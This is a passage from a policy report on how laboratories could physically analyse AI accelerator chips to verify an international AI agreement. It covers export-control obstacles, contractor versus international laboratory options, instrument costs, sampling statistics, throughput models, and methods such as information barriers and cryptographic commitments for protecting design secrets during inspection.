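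Unlike a firm that buys a phone in a shop, inspectors would receive samples from a chip's owner for one purpose only, along with a layout file disclosed in confidence. If an analyst later revealed a detail of the circuit, it would be hard to show that the detail came from an ordinary teardown and not from the file. A contract of sale may also forbid the buyer to take the chip apart. The agreement would have to override such contracts and state exactly what the laboratory could do with its results.

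Export controls are a bigger practical obstacle, because they cover information as well as goods. Under US rules, sending China the technology needed to develop or produce an advanced accelerator requires a licence, and showing it to a Chinese citizen inside the United States can count as an export. A finding that TSMC had made a die probably wouldn't need a licence, but a netlist of the die's matrix-multiplication circuits or a detailed account of how TSMC built the transistors might well need one. Published information is exempt, but inspectors could hardly publish a company's circuits. A Chinese laboratory would also need American permission to receive a sample of a leading Nvidia accelerator.

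The United States has made one relevant exception. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators could violate its export rules, but said it did not intend to pursue people who obtained a chip solely for technical analysis, such as destructive testing. Every member of an AI agreement would need a broader legal exception that covers samples, layout files and results.

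### Contractors, paired laboratories or a new one

Commercial laboratories could start soonest because they already have trained staff and reference chips, and an inspectorate could use one firm to check another. But TechInsights and SemiAnalysis are both North American and sell their findings, and TechInsights is barred from dealing with anyone in China. Adding a Chinese firm such as Cellixsoft would improve the political balance, but it would have commercial conflicts too.

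National laboratories working in pairs would address distrust between states more directly. If an American and a Chinese laboratory both examined chips from the same batch, neither government could suppress a finding alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent by requiring at least two approved laboratories to examine any sample that inspectors send away for analysis. Laboratories must pass regular tests to stay approved.

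A chemist can divide a sample between two laboratories, however, and nobody can usefully divide a die that has to be delayered. Each laboratory would therefore receive different chips. Suppose one chip in ten has an illegal alteration and each laboratory examines five chips without making any mistakes. The chance that a laboratory finds no altered chip is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that exactly one of the two finds any is

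2 × 0.59 × 0.41 ≈ 48 per cent

Two honest, competent laboratories would disagree almost half the time, and each government could accuse the other's laboratory of lying.

Working together on the same die would avoid this. Both teams could watch one laboratory remove each layer, and each team could then keep a copy of the raw images and analyze it separately. If they still disagreed, a laboratory in a third country could examine the same images.

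Governments that did the work jointly would still have an incentive to spy. Each could legally examine the other's best chips up close, and the American laboratories with the most relevant experience have ties to the military or intelligence agencies. For these reasons, companies on both sides might prefer a laboratory that belonged to neither government.

A new international laboratory would have no customers to please and would answer to all the members. It could also keep a permanent collection of reference chips that no contractor could withdraw. The International Atomic Energy Agency has its own laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria, and also sends samples to approved laboratories in its member states.

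The objection is that the necessary skills are scarce. In the 45 nm era, Torrance and James wrote that a modern delayering laboratory had more than a hundred recipes for different processes and materials. Oakley Capital says that TechInsights' patented methods, proprietary equipment, specialised staff and unique database make it hard for others to enter the business, though as an owner of TechInsights it has an incentive to say so. But SemiAnalysis went from nothing to publishable cross-sections in about 18 months. This suggests that a well-funded newcomer could learn the simpler steps fairly quickly, but it doesn't show how long full delayering would take.

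A new laboratory would probably have to recruit from companies and government programmes that the members distrust. It would also depend on its host country for visas, equipment and permission to import samples. A neutral host would help, although many of the instruments and spare parts would still come from countries with export controls.

The most workable arrangement would divide the work by difficulty. Commercial firms acceptable to the members could start with X-rays, floorplans and cross-sections, and an international laboratory could take these over within a few years. These steps are enough to tell what kind of chip a sample is and which process made it. The rarer samples that need delayering could go to pairs of national laboratories working on the same die. The inspectorate would choose the samples itself and regularly slip in chips whose layouts it already knew, to find out which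 laboratories made mistakes.

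## Cost, turnaround and the number of chips laboratories could analyse

An inspectorate that divided its samples this way would still have to decide how many chips to send to each laboratory. The number depends on what instruments and staff cost, how long each analysis takes and how many samples make a check convincing. Public contracts give reliable prices for ordinary electron microscopes, but there is no reliable public price for extracting the whole circuit of a current accelerator, so that cost can only be estimated.

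### What the instruments cost

Universities and government laboratories buy many of the same instruments as chip analysts and often have to publish what they pay. A university in Linz, Austria, bought a general-purpose SEM for €431,451, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *31/2025 Scanning electron microscope* (2025). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) paid ZEISS about $654,000 for a field emission SEM, which produces sharper images, according to the award notice *Sole Source for Field Emission Scanning Electron Microscope (FESEM)* (2023). Mississippi State University's *MSU faculty members secure grant for region’s first advanced scanning electron microscope* (2025) reports a grant of more than $700,000 for a model with fewer than ten units in North America. The University of Southampton paid £1.45 million for an SEM that can take wafers 200 millimetres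 across and show details smaller than a nanometre, according to Contracts Finder (2024), a British government register.

An SEM with an ion beam usually costs more than a million euros, pounds or dollars. The Publications Office of the EU lists one in Estonia at €1,008,000, and the British register Find a Tender lists one for the University of Bristol at £1.5 million. The Bristol machine has a cooled stage for frozen cells, which a chip laboratory would not need. The US National Institutes of Health ordered a plasma FIB-SEM for up to $1.8 million, according to HigherGov's *Plasma-Focused Ion Beam Scanning Electron Microscope (FIB-SEM)* (2025). The most expensive system in these records is a three-beam microscope, for which Temple University received $3.3 million, according to the university's *New cutting edge microscope will advance regions medical energy research* (2025).

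In April 2026 University College Cork signed a €5.5 million contract for two TEMs and a FIB-SEM for its Tyndall National Institute, according to TED's *Supply, Delivery and Installation of a Transmission Electron Microscopy (TEM) Suite* (2026). This contract is the best guide to the price of a cross-section laboratory. The first TEM is for the finest atomic detail and the second is for fast routine work, while the FIB-SEM cuts the lamellae for both. An inspectorate could measure fins, gates and wires without the first TEM, so it could probably spend less.

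The Tyndall contract and the National Institutes of Health order each received only one bid, both from FEI, a subsidiary of Thermo Fisher Scientific, which also supplied the Southampton and Bristol instruments. In 2023 NIST paid the same company $5.26 million, according to *Suite of Focused Ion Beam and Scanning Electron Microscope Instruments* (2023). An international laboratory might therefore have little power to negotiate the price and would depend on an American supplier for repairs.

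No reliable price is public for a multi-beam SEM or for the argon-beam machines that delayer whole dies. The closest published figures come from neuroscience, where researchers want to map every connection in a mouse brain. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) estimates that electron microscopy facilities for this would cost hundreds of millions to billions of dollars to build and maintain. Those totals don't show the price of one machine, and a brain requires far more images than a chip. The same review describes modified TEMs that cost only $250,000 each, but they image thin slices and could not photograph the surface of a die.

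Maintenance adds a smaller amount each year. The United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory pays £77,028 before tax for almost a year's servicing and repairs on one FIB instrument and one SEM, according to Find Tender's *Service Contract for Helios NanoLab600i* (2025). That is roughly $50,000 per instrument.

### What laboratories charge

Chip analysis firms rarely publish their prices. SemiAnalysis, for example, asks customers to contact its sales staff about custom teardowns. The most useful public figures come from the research on reading antifuses, which cites a commercial quote of just over $3,000 per TEM specimen and university rates of $200 an hour for a FIB and $165 an hour for staff.

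The FIB rate looks reasonable given the procurement records. A $1.8 million instrument that lasts ten years costs $180,000 a year, or $230,000 with maintenance. If the laboratory used it for 2,600 hours a year, the instrument and its maintenance would cost about $88 an hour. The remaining $112 of the hourly rate has to cover the building, consumables and the hours when nobody has booked the machine. Commercial firms also have to make a profit, so an inspectorate should expect to pay them more than it would pay a university.

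### How long a teardown takes

Huawei launched its Mate 80 phones on 25 November 2025. TechInsights publicly identified the process used to make the Kirin 9030 processor 16 days later, on 11 December. In that time the firm had to obtain a phone, remove the processor and measure it. TechInsights described the work as exploratory, and did not publish its detailed process analysis until March 2026, more than three months after the launch.

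Sixteen days is probably close to the best case, since a firm with an eager audience will put such a chip ahead of other work. The laboratory may still be able to handle more than two chips a month, because several samples can be at different stages at once. A treaty inspection would probably start more slowly, since inspectors would have to seal, transport and register the sample, and might have to wait for an export licence.

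The Ascend 910C findings took longer to reach the public. Bloomberg reported them 39 days after TechInsights confirmed its first analyses. That interval includes any time the firm spent checking its results and journalists spent seeking comment, so the laboratory work may have taken much less time.

Ahmad and Wagner published their Kirin 9030 measurements on 14 June 2026. One of the phones they opened contained memory packaged in the week of 3 November 2025, so tearing down that phone and writing up the results took at most 32 weeks. They also had to set up a new laboratory, so their timing is a poor guide to how fast an established laboratory could work.

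No dated public example exists of a full extraction on a current chip. Gehrmann and colleagues write that preparing and imaging a chip can take weeks to months, and *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* similarly estimates several months for an older processor.

### How many samples inspectors need

If a fraction *f* of the chips are undeclared or altered and inspectors examine *n* chips at random, the probability that they find at least one is

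P = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

For a 95 per cent chance of success, *n* must be about 3/*f*. The table shows how quickly *n* grows as the offending chips become rarer. It assumes each accelerator costs $30,000, a plausible price for a leading model.

| Share of chips that offend | Samples for 95 per cent confidence | Value of the chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1 per cent | 299 | $9 million |
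| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | $90 million |
| 0.01 per cent | 29,956 | $900 million |

The formula holds only if the laboratory recognises every offending chip it examines. If it recognised only seven in ten, the rate at which Puschner and colleagues found changes on their 28 nm chip, inspectors would need 427 samples instead of 299 to find a problem affecting 1 per cent of chips. More samples would not help inspectors find undeclared dies that match the declared design exactly or never enter the declared stock.

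### A model of one laboratory's capacity

The number of samples a laboratory can finish depends on its slowest tool:

results per month = (tools × 730 hours × share of time in use) ÷ (hours per attempt × attempts per result)

The model laboratory has four preparation stations, the same three instruments as the Tyndall suite, one delayering machine and one multi-beam SEM. These assumptions apply to all three levels of analysis:

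- A machine that needs an operator is in use 30 per cent of the time, or 219 hours a month. This is slightly more than one working shift on weekdays.
- The multi-beam SEM runs day and night and is in use 70 per cent of the time, or 511 hours a month.

For a floorplan photograph, the model assumes six hours at a preparation station to open the package, thin the silicon and photograph the die with infrared light. It also assumes that one package in six is spoiled, so each result takes an average of 1.2 attempts. Courbon needed less than 40 minutes to prepare an ordinary processor, but an accelerator has a large, fragile package and more silicon to remove.

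A cross-section uses eight lamellae, because each of two regions is cut in two directions and each cut has a spare. In the model, each lamella takes three hours of FIB time and two hours of TEM time. Demarest and colleagues could cut one in half an hour, but the analyst also has to load the sample, find the right place and sometimes thin the lamella again. A quarter of the work has to be repeated.

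Full-chip extraction requires imaging thirty surfaces. For each one, the model allows 12 hours to expose and check the surface and 27 hours to image it, which is the time a multi-beam SEM would need per layer of an accelerator. The 12 hours are a guess, because no one has published the time needed to delayer a whole modern die. The laboratory processes two dies in full, so that a mistake on one need not ruin the result.

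| | Floorplan | Cross-section | Full-chip extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest tool | Preparation stations | FIB-SEM | Delayering machine |
| Number of tools | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Hours per attempt | 6 | 24 | 360 |
| Attempts per result | 1.2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Results per month | 122 | 7.3 | 0.3 |

In a year, one laboratory could therefore photograph about 1,460 floorplans, analyze 88 cross-sections, and delayer and image enough dies for three or four full extractions. It would need about nine operators, plus perhaps ten analysts for the extractions. At $165 an hour, these nineteen people would cost $6.3 million a year, about the purchase price of the Tyndall suite.

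The floorplan figure depends mostly on how many hours each package takes. If awkward packages took 12 hours each instead of six, output would fall to 61 a month, but the laboratory could restore it by adding four stations.

The FIB-SEM is the bottleneck for cross-sections. The two TEMs could handle 22 samples a month, three times as many as one FIB-SEM can supply. A second FIB-SEM would double the output for roughly $1.8 million. Automating the existing one to run overnight would raise its output to 17 a month.

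For extractions, the multi-beam SEM needs 1,620 hours, or 3.2 months, and the delayering machine needs 3.3 months, so both would have to become faster to shorten the job much. One ordinary SEM would need about 290 years to image both dies at the rate Puschner and colleagues achieved on their 28 nm chip.

### The price of extracting a whole circuit

The model so far covers only the work up to producing the images. Software must then trace the wires, and people must correct its errors. The next table gives the estimated cost of the complete job, using the university rates for operators and machines. The $500 hourly rate for the multi-beam SEM is a guess because the machine's price is not public.

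| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delayering | 720 hours at $365, including an operator | $0.26 million |
| Imaging | 1,620 hours at $500 | $0.81 million |
| Tracing wires | 15 wiring layers, 48,700 hours each on an H100, at $2 an hour | $1.46 million |
| Correcting errors | 2,000 hours at $165 | $0.33 million |
| Total | | $2.9 million |

The tracing time is estimated from SAMSEM's speed on images with 4-nanometre pixels. Tracing could take less time because the upper layers have larger wires and need fewer pixels. But 730,000 hours of computing would take sixteen H100s more than five years. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would confine any cluster larger than that to a declared facility, so the inspectorate might have to declare and monitor its own computers.

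The most uncertain assumption is the time needed to correct errors. Even at SAMSEM's lower error rate, fixing every mistake on an accelerator die by hand would take about 200,000 hours. The table assumes that software can resolve 99 per cent of the mistakes by comparing repeated blocks and checking the result against the declared layout. No published test on an accelerator supports that figure, and small changes to it have a large effect:

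| Share of errors left for people | Time for ten analysts | Cost of the whole extraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 5 weeks | $2.9 million |
| 10 per cent | 1 year | $5.8 million |
| 100 per cent | 10 years | $36 million |

Doubling the delayering time would add only about $0.26 million to the price but would halve the number of extractions the laboratory could do. An inspectorate planning full extractions should therefore measure the error rate on a real accelerator before buying more microscopes.

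### Laboratory output and factory output

Suppose a leading factory processes 100,000 wafers a month and uses a tenth of them for accelerators. With 60 dies per wafer and two dies per package, it could produce up to 300,000 accelerators a month, worth $9 billion. The model laboratory could photograph the floorplan of about one in 2,500 of these accelerators, take cross-sections of one in 41,000 and extract the circuit of one in a million.

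The number of samples needed depends on the share of offending chips and hardly at all on total production, so these ratios are less discouraging than they look. A sample of 299 has a 95 per cent chance of finding a problem that affects 1 per cent of the chips, whether the factory made 30,000 accelerators or three million. If 299 chips were destroyed out of a month's production of 300,000, the owner would lose about 0.1 per cent of that month's output.

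One per cent of an output of 300,000 accelerators is 3,000, far more than the draft treaty's limit of sixteen H100s for an undeclared cluster. If only sixteen of the 300,000 had been altered, inspectors would have to destroy more than 50,000, worth over $1.5 billion, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. An inspectorate could afford to check whether a factory's output was broadly as declared, but it could not find every small batch of altered accelerators by destroying samples.

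Taking dies before packaging would reduce the loss. If a finished wafer costs $18,000, each of its sixty dies costs $300, a hundredth of the price of the complete accelerator. The factory could also supply dies that had failed their electrical tests, which are made with the same masks and process as the good ones and are almost worthless. But inspectors could not use unpackaged dies to check the memory or to detect whether somebody later substituted another die, so they would still need some finished accelerators from data centres.

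### Cheap checks on many chips, deep analysis of a few

An inspectorate could analyse some samples in more depth than others, for example by photographing the floorplans of 300 accelerators, taking cross-sections of 30 of them and extracting the circuit of one. The table compares this plan with applying one level of analysis to all 300. The number destroyed includes packages spoiled during opening and the four extra accelerators set aside for each full extraction.

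| Plan for 300 samples | Laboratory cost | Accelerators destroyed | Time in the model laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floorplans only | $0.8 million | 360 | 2.5 months |
| Floorplans and cross-sections of all | $6.3 million | 360 | 3.4 years |
| Full extraction of all | $860 million | 1,500 | 82 years |
| 300 floorplans, 30 cross-sections, 1 extraction | $4.2 million | 364 | 4 months |

In the mixed plan, the accelerators cost $10.9 million, more than twice as much as the laboratory work, and the total is about $15 million. One laboratory could complete nearly three such rounds a year, so checking ten accelerator models once a year would take four laboratories and about $150 million. If inspectors could use unpackaged dies for most of the samples, the laboratory work would become the larger expense.

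Each level would detect a different kind of cheating. Inspectors with 300 floorplans would have a 95 per cent chance of catching a substituted die that appears in 1 per cent of the accelerators. With 30 cross-sections, they would have the same chance of catching a different manufacturing process only if it appears in about 10 per cent. The single extraction would mainly detect a change in the masks, because that would affect every die.

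Inspectors should choose most of the 30 cross-sections at random. If they examined only chips with suspicious floorplans, a manufacturer could evade them by making a die with the right floorplan on the wrong process. Inspectors would also need spare capacity for false alarms. If 2 per cent of honest chips looked odd in the first check, perhaps because the manufacturer sold an unlisted variant, six cross-sections would go to those chips. The remaining 24 would still give a 92 per cent chance of detecting a process used for a tenth of production.

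Imaging one complete layer could be an intermediate step, but most of the cost would come from checking false alarms. At the assumed rate, 27 hours on a multi-beam SEM costs about $13,500, and the software in the 2023 test took only two to five hours per chip to compare the image with the layout file. Analysts would need 5,000 hours to check an accelerator's false alarms, which would cost $825,000. Imaging a second die to filter out false alarms caused by dust would cost far less.

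### Which costs are falling

The cost of image analysis is falling fastest. With earlier programs, analysts usually labelled some images from each layer by hand and trained or adjusted the software for that layer. Gehrmann and colleagues trained SAMSEM once, in about 69 hours on a single H100, which would cost less than $150 at $2 an hour. The trained program can process images of a new chip without further adjustment, even on consumer hardware.

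Training costs little compared with preparing and photographing a chip, as Gehrmann and colleagues argue, but running the program on an accelerator is the largest item in the estimate for a full extraction. A version ten times faster would save $1.3 million per chip, and this kind of saving seems likely because nobody has yet had much reason to make the program fast. AI agents have already made the later work of interpreting a clean netlist cheap, at least for small circuits.

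Multi-beam imaging is also getting faster. ZEISS says the MultiSEM 706 acquires images up to four times as fast as its predecessor, which the company rates at a maximum of 1.22 billion pixels a second. Four times that rate would cover a layer of an accelerator die in less than three hours. The 27 hours in the model correspond to only about half a billion pixels a second, so shortening the pauses between images could save more time than a faster beam. The prices of both microscopes are unknown, so it is unclear whether each image has become cheaper.

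Sample preparation shows less sign of progress. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers often tested their software on a single layer of one chip because preparation and imaging are tedious and costly. Karadağ and colleagues reported in 2026 that the field still needs equipment worth millions of dollars, and new designs with power wiring on the back add work. The automated delayering systems presented in 2026 may eventually reduce the labour, but so far they have been shown only on small areas or coarse package layers. Procurement prices do not show a trend either, because every buyer ordered a different instrument.

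Skilled staff may be the hardest cost to reduce. Karadağ and colleagues expect people to keep correcting the software's output, and note that hardware reverse engineering has no large community of hobbyists like the one that trains many software analysts. An inspectorate could buy instruments faster than its analysts could gain experience; the contract for the National Institutes of Health's plasma FIB-SEM, for example, runs for only four months. It would have to begin recruiting and training well before its first inspection, and keep its analysts practising on known chips when they had few suspicious ones to examine.

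## Protecting design and process secrets during the analysis

Analysts who spend years examining the world's best chips will learn much more about them than verification requires. For example, a laboratory that extracts an accelerator's circuit to look for a hidden function also learns how its designers made it fast. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls this problem the transparency-security tradeoff and gives cases where it obstructed or prevented inspections. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system, partly because effective checks could reveal the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies.

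According to the same report, the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond the answer, and how much rivals can find out on their own. The last factor helps chip inspectors, because rivals can usually buy the chips and examine them themselves.

### What each step exposes

An accelerator contains the secrets of several companies, and each step of the analysis exposes different ones.

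| Step | What it exposes | Whose secret it is |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays and opening the package | Arrangement of dies, bumps and bridges | Designer and packaging company |
| Examining a memory stack | Die thickness, vias, bonding and underfill | Memory maker |
| Floorplan | Number, size and position of the blocks | Designer |
| Cross-section | Dimensions and materials of transistors and wires | Foundry |
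| Extracting a region or the whole chip | Circuits and wiring | Designer, and whoever supplied the standard cells |
| Reading antifuses | Keys and settings | Chip's maker or user |

Lee, Wilson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* that a leaked design could help competitors copy a product. It could also harm users, who might receive unreliable counterfeits for critical equipment. A leaked key could do more immediate damage if the same key protected other chips. Inspectors could avoid that risk by taking chips before anyone stored keys in them, or the owner could cancel the keys of every sampled chip.

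### What a buyer could already learn

A well-equipped buyer could learn almost everything in the table from a chip on sale. TechInsights already sells analyses of the floorplan of Nvidia's B200 and the construction of the B300's memory stacks. A treaty laboratory that measured the same features would add little to what competitors know. Extracting a full netlist, however, might cost $3 million to $36 million. That expense protects the designer, and a leak from the laboratory would let competitors avoid it.

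The layout file is more sensitive than the chip because it can contain names and groupings that an analyst would otherwise have to work out from the gates. But several companies may already hold a copy. HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* describes a designer passing a netlist to an outside design house, which produces the layout and sends it to the foundry. These companies have contracts with one another and need the file to do their work, whereas an inspectorate might employ people from a rival country.

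Unreleased chips and wafers reveal much more. A chip taken before its launch shows competitors the next floorplan months early. A half-finished wafer may still have the lines that the foundry printed before doubling or quadrupling them, which Ahmad and Wagner had to infer from SMIC's finished wires, and temporary layers that are later removed. A complete wafer still has the test circuits in the narrow lanes between the dies, which the saw normally destroys. Testing the wafer would also show what share of the dies work, a figure that foundries guard closely.

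Sampling wafers or unpackaged dies would therefore save money but reduce secrecy. Single dies from a product already on sale would be a reasonable compromise, since they reveal little about the foundry's yield. Baker and colleagues add that thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the design information for leading AI chips, which may limit the harm from disclosure. Disclosure could still harm a designer if nobody has stolen its newest design, or if only one competitor has its secrets.

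### Working on the owner's premises

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for inspecting sites that hold legitimate secrets. They apply to challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another at short notice. Under the convention's provisions for managed access, the inspected state may:

- remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present;
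- have inspectors choose at random which buildings to enter;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain places.

A state that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way. The state's own representatives take the samples while inspectors watch, and the analysis takes place on site where possible.

These rules have rarely been tested in a real dispute. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that such inspections tend to go unused when a great power backs the violator.

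A chip company could host an analysis on similar terms. Inspectors would choose a chip, photograph and seal it, and then watch the company's technicians open and image it. The company could keep every sample, image and memory card in the building. The inspectors' main worry would be that the microscope was displaying stored images of a compliant chip. To detect this, they could cut a small random pattern into the die just before imaging and check that it appeared in the right place. They could also bring reference chips whose dimensions they already knew.

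Software might still insert the pattern into a fake image, so the inspectors would need the right to move the sample, change the magnification or ask for another cut without warning. Even then, some doubt would remain as long as the company controlled the microscope.

Managed access is most practical for cross-sections, because chip makers already have the equipment and the work takes days. But managed access can't stop inspectors from remembering what they see. The convention requires its inspectorate's staff to sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. But the inspectorate limits employment to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say is already causing a brain drain. A chip inspectorate with the same limit would regularly send people with valuable knowledge back to the industry.

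### Reporting answers without images

Inspectors can sometimes get the result they need without seeing an image. Chemical weapons inspectors, for example, can run their instruments in a "blinded" mode, in which the software identifies the substances in a sample but reports only those on an agreed list. A factory can then show that it has no nerve agent without revealing what else it makes.

Nuclear weapons experts developed a stricter version called an information barrier. A warhead's radiation can show whether it contains plutonium, but it also gives clues to its design. An information barrier puts the radiation detector and its computer in a closed box whose only output is a light, such as green for yes and red for no. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such a system to check whether an object contained plutonium, whether the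 mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and whether the mass exceeded an agreed threshold. No treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm a real warhead.

A similar box could process a microscope's images, measure the fins, gates and wires, and report whether they matched the declared process. The software would need some tolerance, because measurements of the same process can differ by a few per cent.

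It would also need a limit on the number of questions. Suppose inspectors know that a gate pitch is between 40 and 60 nanometres. They ask whether it is above 50, then whether it is above 45 or 55, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so after five answers they know the pitch to within

20 nm ÷ 2<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.6 nm

The two sides would therefore have to fix the questions and thresholds before the analysis began.

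A bare "no" from the analysis may reveal too little. Dust or an unlisted variant could make a legitimate chip fail, and the owner would want to know why. Baker and colleagues describe a range of options for auditors of AI systems, from one yes-or-no result to unlimited intermediate data. In between, an auditor could receive a fixed amount of extra information, such as which part of a declaration needs more scrutiny. For a chip, the software might report which dimension was wrong, then release one image of it if the dispute continued.

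The owner could check for leaks by reading the program's code and recording everything that left the box. The inspectors could test the program's accuracy with chips they had prepared, only some of which matched the declaration. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from a workshop on blockchain technology, suggests deciding in advance which test chips are altered, locking that list cryptographically, and revealing it only after the analysts have reported. The participants did not settle what should happen if an analyst flagged a chip not on the list. Such a flag could be a real violation, a mistake or a false accusation.

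### Equipment that both sides have to trust

The hardest problem with an information barrier is making sure that both sides can trust the box. Warhead specialists divide this into certification, which assures the host that the box leaks nothing, and authentication, which assures the inspectors that its answer is true. Inspectors who supply the box could hide a recorder inside it, while a host who supplies it could add a hidden switch that turns the light green. Once the box has measured a real warhead, the host won't let the inspectors take the box away to examine it, because it may still contain secret data.

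Britain and Norway explored one solution in a joint project that began in 2007. The two sides design a simple box together and build several copies, and the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described another approach, an information barrier they built around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with only a few thousand transistors. Experts can check a chip this simple under a microscope, and its makers could hardly have sabotaged it to subvert a warhead inspection decades later.

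Inspectors need trustworthy chips to check whether other chips are trustworthy. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that confidentiality technology is secure only on equipment that the inspecting side has other reasons to trust. A 1975 processor could do a simple check, such as comparing a few pitches with a list, but tracing an accelerator's wiring might take 730,000 hours on an H100. For inspectors who operate their own equipment, Baker and colleagues suggest running the same calculation on devices from different suppliers. A backdoor in one device would then make the results disagree, unless the suppliers had coordinated.

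*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes splitting the work of monitoring AI workloads between two kinds of hardware. Large computers do the heavy calculations in a room without a network connection, while small, simple devices compare results and control what information leaves the room. Each side has to trust only its own devices.

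A chip laboratory could adopt the same division of work. The owner's accelerators would trace the wires, and a small computer supplied by the inspectors would redo a random sample of the tracing. This computer would never leave the room, and a device supplied by the owner would check every message before it went out. The inspectors could then detect widespread falsification without trusting the accelerators, though they might miss a single false result.

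### Sealed computers and coarse images

An isolated room protects the images only if nobody can carry them out. With 4-nanometre pixels and no overlap between tiles, images of thirty layers of an accelerator die would fill about 1,500 terabytes, which would be hard to smuggle out. But a thief who wanted only the design of one multiplication block could take images of a square 0.1 millimetres wide on all thirty layers, which would fill 19 gigabytes and fit on a phone.

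The laboratory could encrypt the images and split the key between the two sides, so that neither could decrypt them alone. It would also have to seal the computers so that each side could tell if the other had opened them overnight. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests identifying chips with adhesive glitter and photographs, because a random pattern of flakes is very hard to copy. The same method could be used to seal a computer case.

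Limiting the image resolution makes some of these precautions unnecessary. An image with 1-micrometre pixels is detailed enough to count processor cores and large memory arrays, but it cannot show the transistors in a standard cell 228 nanometres high. If the laboratory used a light microscope, which cannot show individual transistors, the owner would not have to trust software to enforce the limit. Inspectors could check the image by comparing it with their own image of the same product bought on the open market.

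Limiting the region analysed mainly protects the chip's design. A lamella a few micrometres wide reveals the dimensions of the structures the foundry makes but almost nothing about the designer's circuit. An inspectorate could give floorplans and cross-sections to separate teams so that no analyst learned both. For circuit extraction, the inspectors would have to choose the region, because an owner could choose one that left out a forbidden circuit.

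### Comparing a chip with a committed layout file

Inspectors need at least part of the layout file to compare a circuit with its declared design. A cryptographic commitment lets the owner lock in the file's contents without handing it over. The owner runs the file through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string. Changing even one polygon would produce a different string, and recovering the file from the string is impractical. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests using several hash functions in parallel, so that a flaw in one would not be enough to fake a match.

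Inspectors could not simply hash their microscope images and compare the strings. The images contain noise and never match the file exactly, so the strings would always differ. The inspectors have to see some of the file, but they can make do with a small random part:

1. The owner divides the layout into squares 0.1 millimetres wide. An 800-square-millimetre die has 80,000 of them, each covering all the layers.
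2. The owner adds a different long random number to each square and hashes it. Without these numbers, inspectors who suspected that a square contained a familiar memory circuit could hash their guess and see whether it matched.
3. The owner hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one string remains. The inspectorate receives this string before it selects any chips.
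4. After the inspectors have taken a chip, the two sides choose squares at random. Each side contributes a secret number that it has already committed to, so neither can control the choice.
5. The owner reveals those squares and their random numbers, along with 17 intermediate hashes for each. The inspectors use these to confirm that the squares belong to the original file.
6. The laboratory photographs the same squares on the chip and compares them with the revealed parts of the file.

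If 1 per cent of the squares differed from the declared design, checking 299 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding a difference, assuming the comparison made no mistakes. The owner would reveal less than 0.4 per cent of the layout. But if a hidden change affected only one square, the inspectors would have about a 1 in 270 chance of choosing it. The method therefore works well for checking that a design is broadly as declared, but it is unlikely to find a small Trojan.

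The commitment protects only the file. The laboratory could still secretly photograph more of the die, so the owner would have to watch the microscope or control its stage. The foundry would also want to protect its corrections to the designer's polygons. If the images were compared with the original polygons, with some allowance for the differences, the revealed squares would not contain the exact corrections.

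*Silicon Provenance*, an article from SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, describes using hashes to tie design files and manufacturing records to finished chips. A hash can prove that a file has not changed since its owner committed to it, but showing that a chip matches the file requires measuring the chip.

An inspectorate may also be able to check a design for forbidden functions without reading it. *BlindMarket* (2026) addresses a similar problem for companies that license ready-made circuit designs to one another. The buyer wants to test a design before paying, but the seller doesn't want to reveal it, and the buyer's tests may also be confidential. The system expresses a test as a logical formula and checks whether any combination of inputs satisfies it, without revealing the design to the buyer or the test to the seller. An earlier private method, ppSAT, scaled too poorly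 to be practical for hardware designs. An inspectorate would need evidence that BlindMarket could handle circuits as large as an AI accelerator's, and would still have to confirm that the chip matches the tested file.

### Destroying the remains and the data

After the analysis, the owner will want the laboratory to destroy everything. Both sides could watch technicians grind up the leftover silicon and lamellae and shred the drives. The owner would then know that no physical copy remained in the room, but could not rule out an earlier theft.

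Destroying a chip also removes the evidence needed to confirm the analyst's conclusion, a problem raised in the workshop notes on Trojan detection. One suggestion is to stop partway and keep the remaining pieces. But a partly destroyed chip can no longer be identified electronically, so the owner could claim that the pieces came from another chip. Inspectors could reduce this risk by recording the chip's serial number before opening it and having both sides sign photographs of the die at each stage.

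The laboratory could keep the images and remains under two locks, one for each side, for perhaps ninety days, so that either side could object before they were destroyed. If neither objected, the two sides would destroy everything together and keep only the agreed result and a hash of the image files. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the circuit, but if someone later published a supposed image file from the inspection, either side could use the hash to check whether it was genuine. If either side disputed the result, the laboratory would have to keep the material until a third party had examined it.

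### Neutral authorities and shared software

A neutral third party could make most of these arrangements easier. It could hold the second half of an encryption key, run the comparison software or examine disputed images. Ilhan and colleagues argue that neutral authorities and privacy-preserving ways of sharing data could help overcome the chip industry's opacity. They want shared methods that independent auditors can check and that work across jurisdictions, even between geopolitical competitors.

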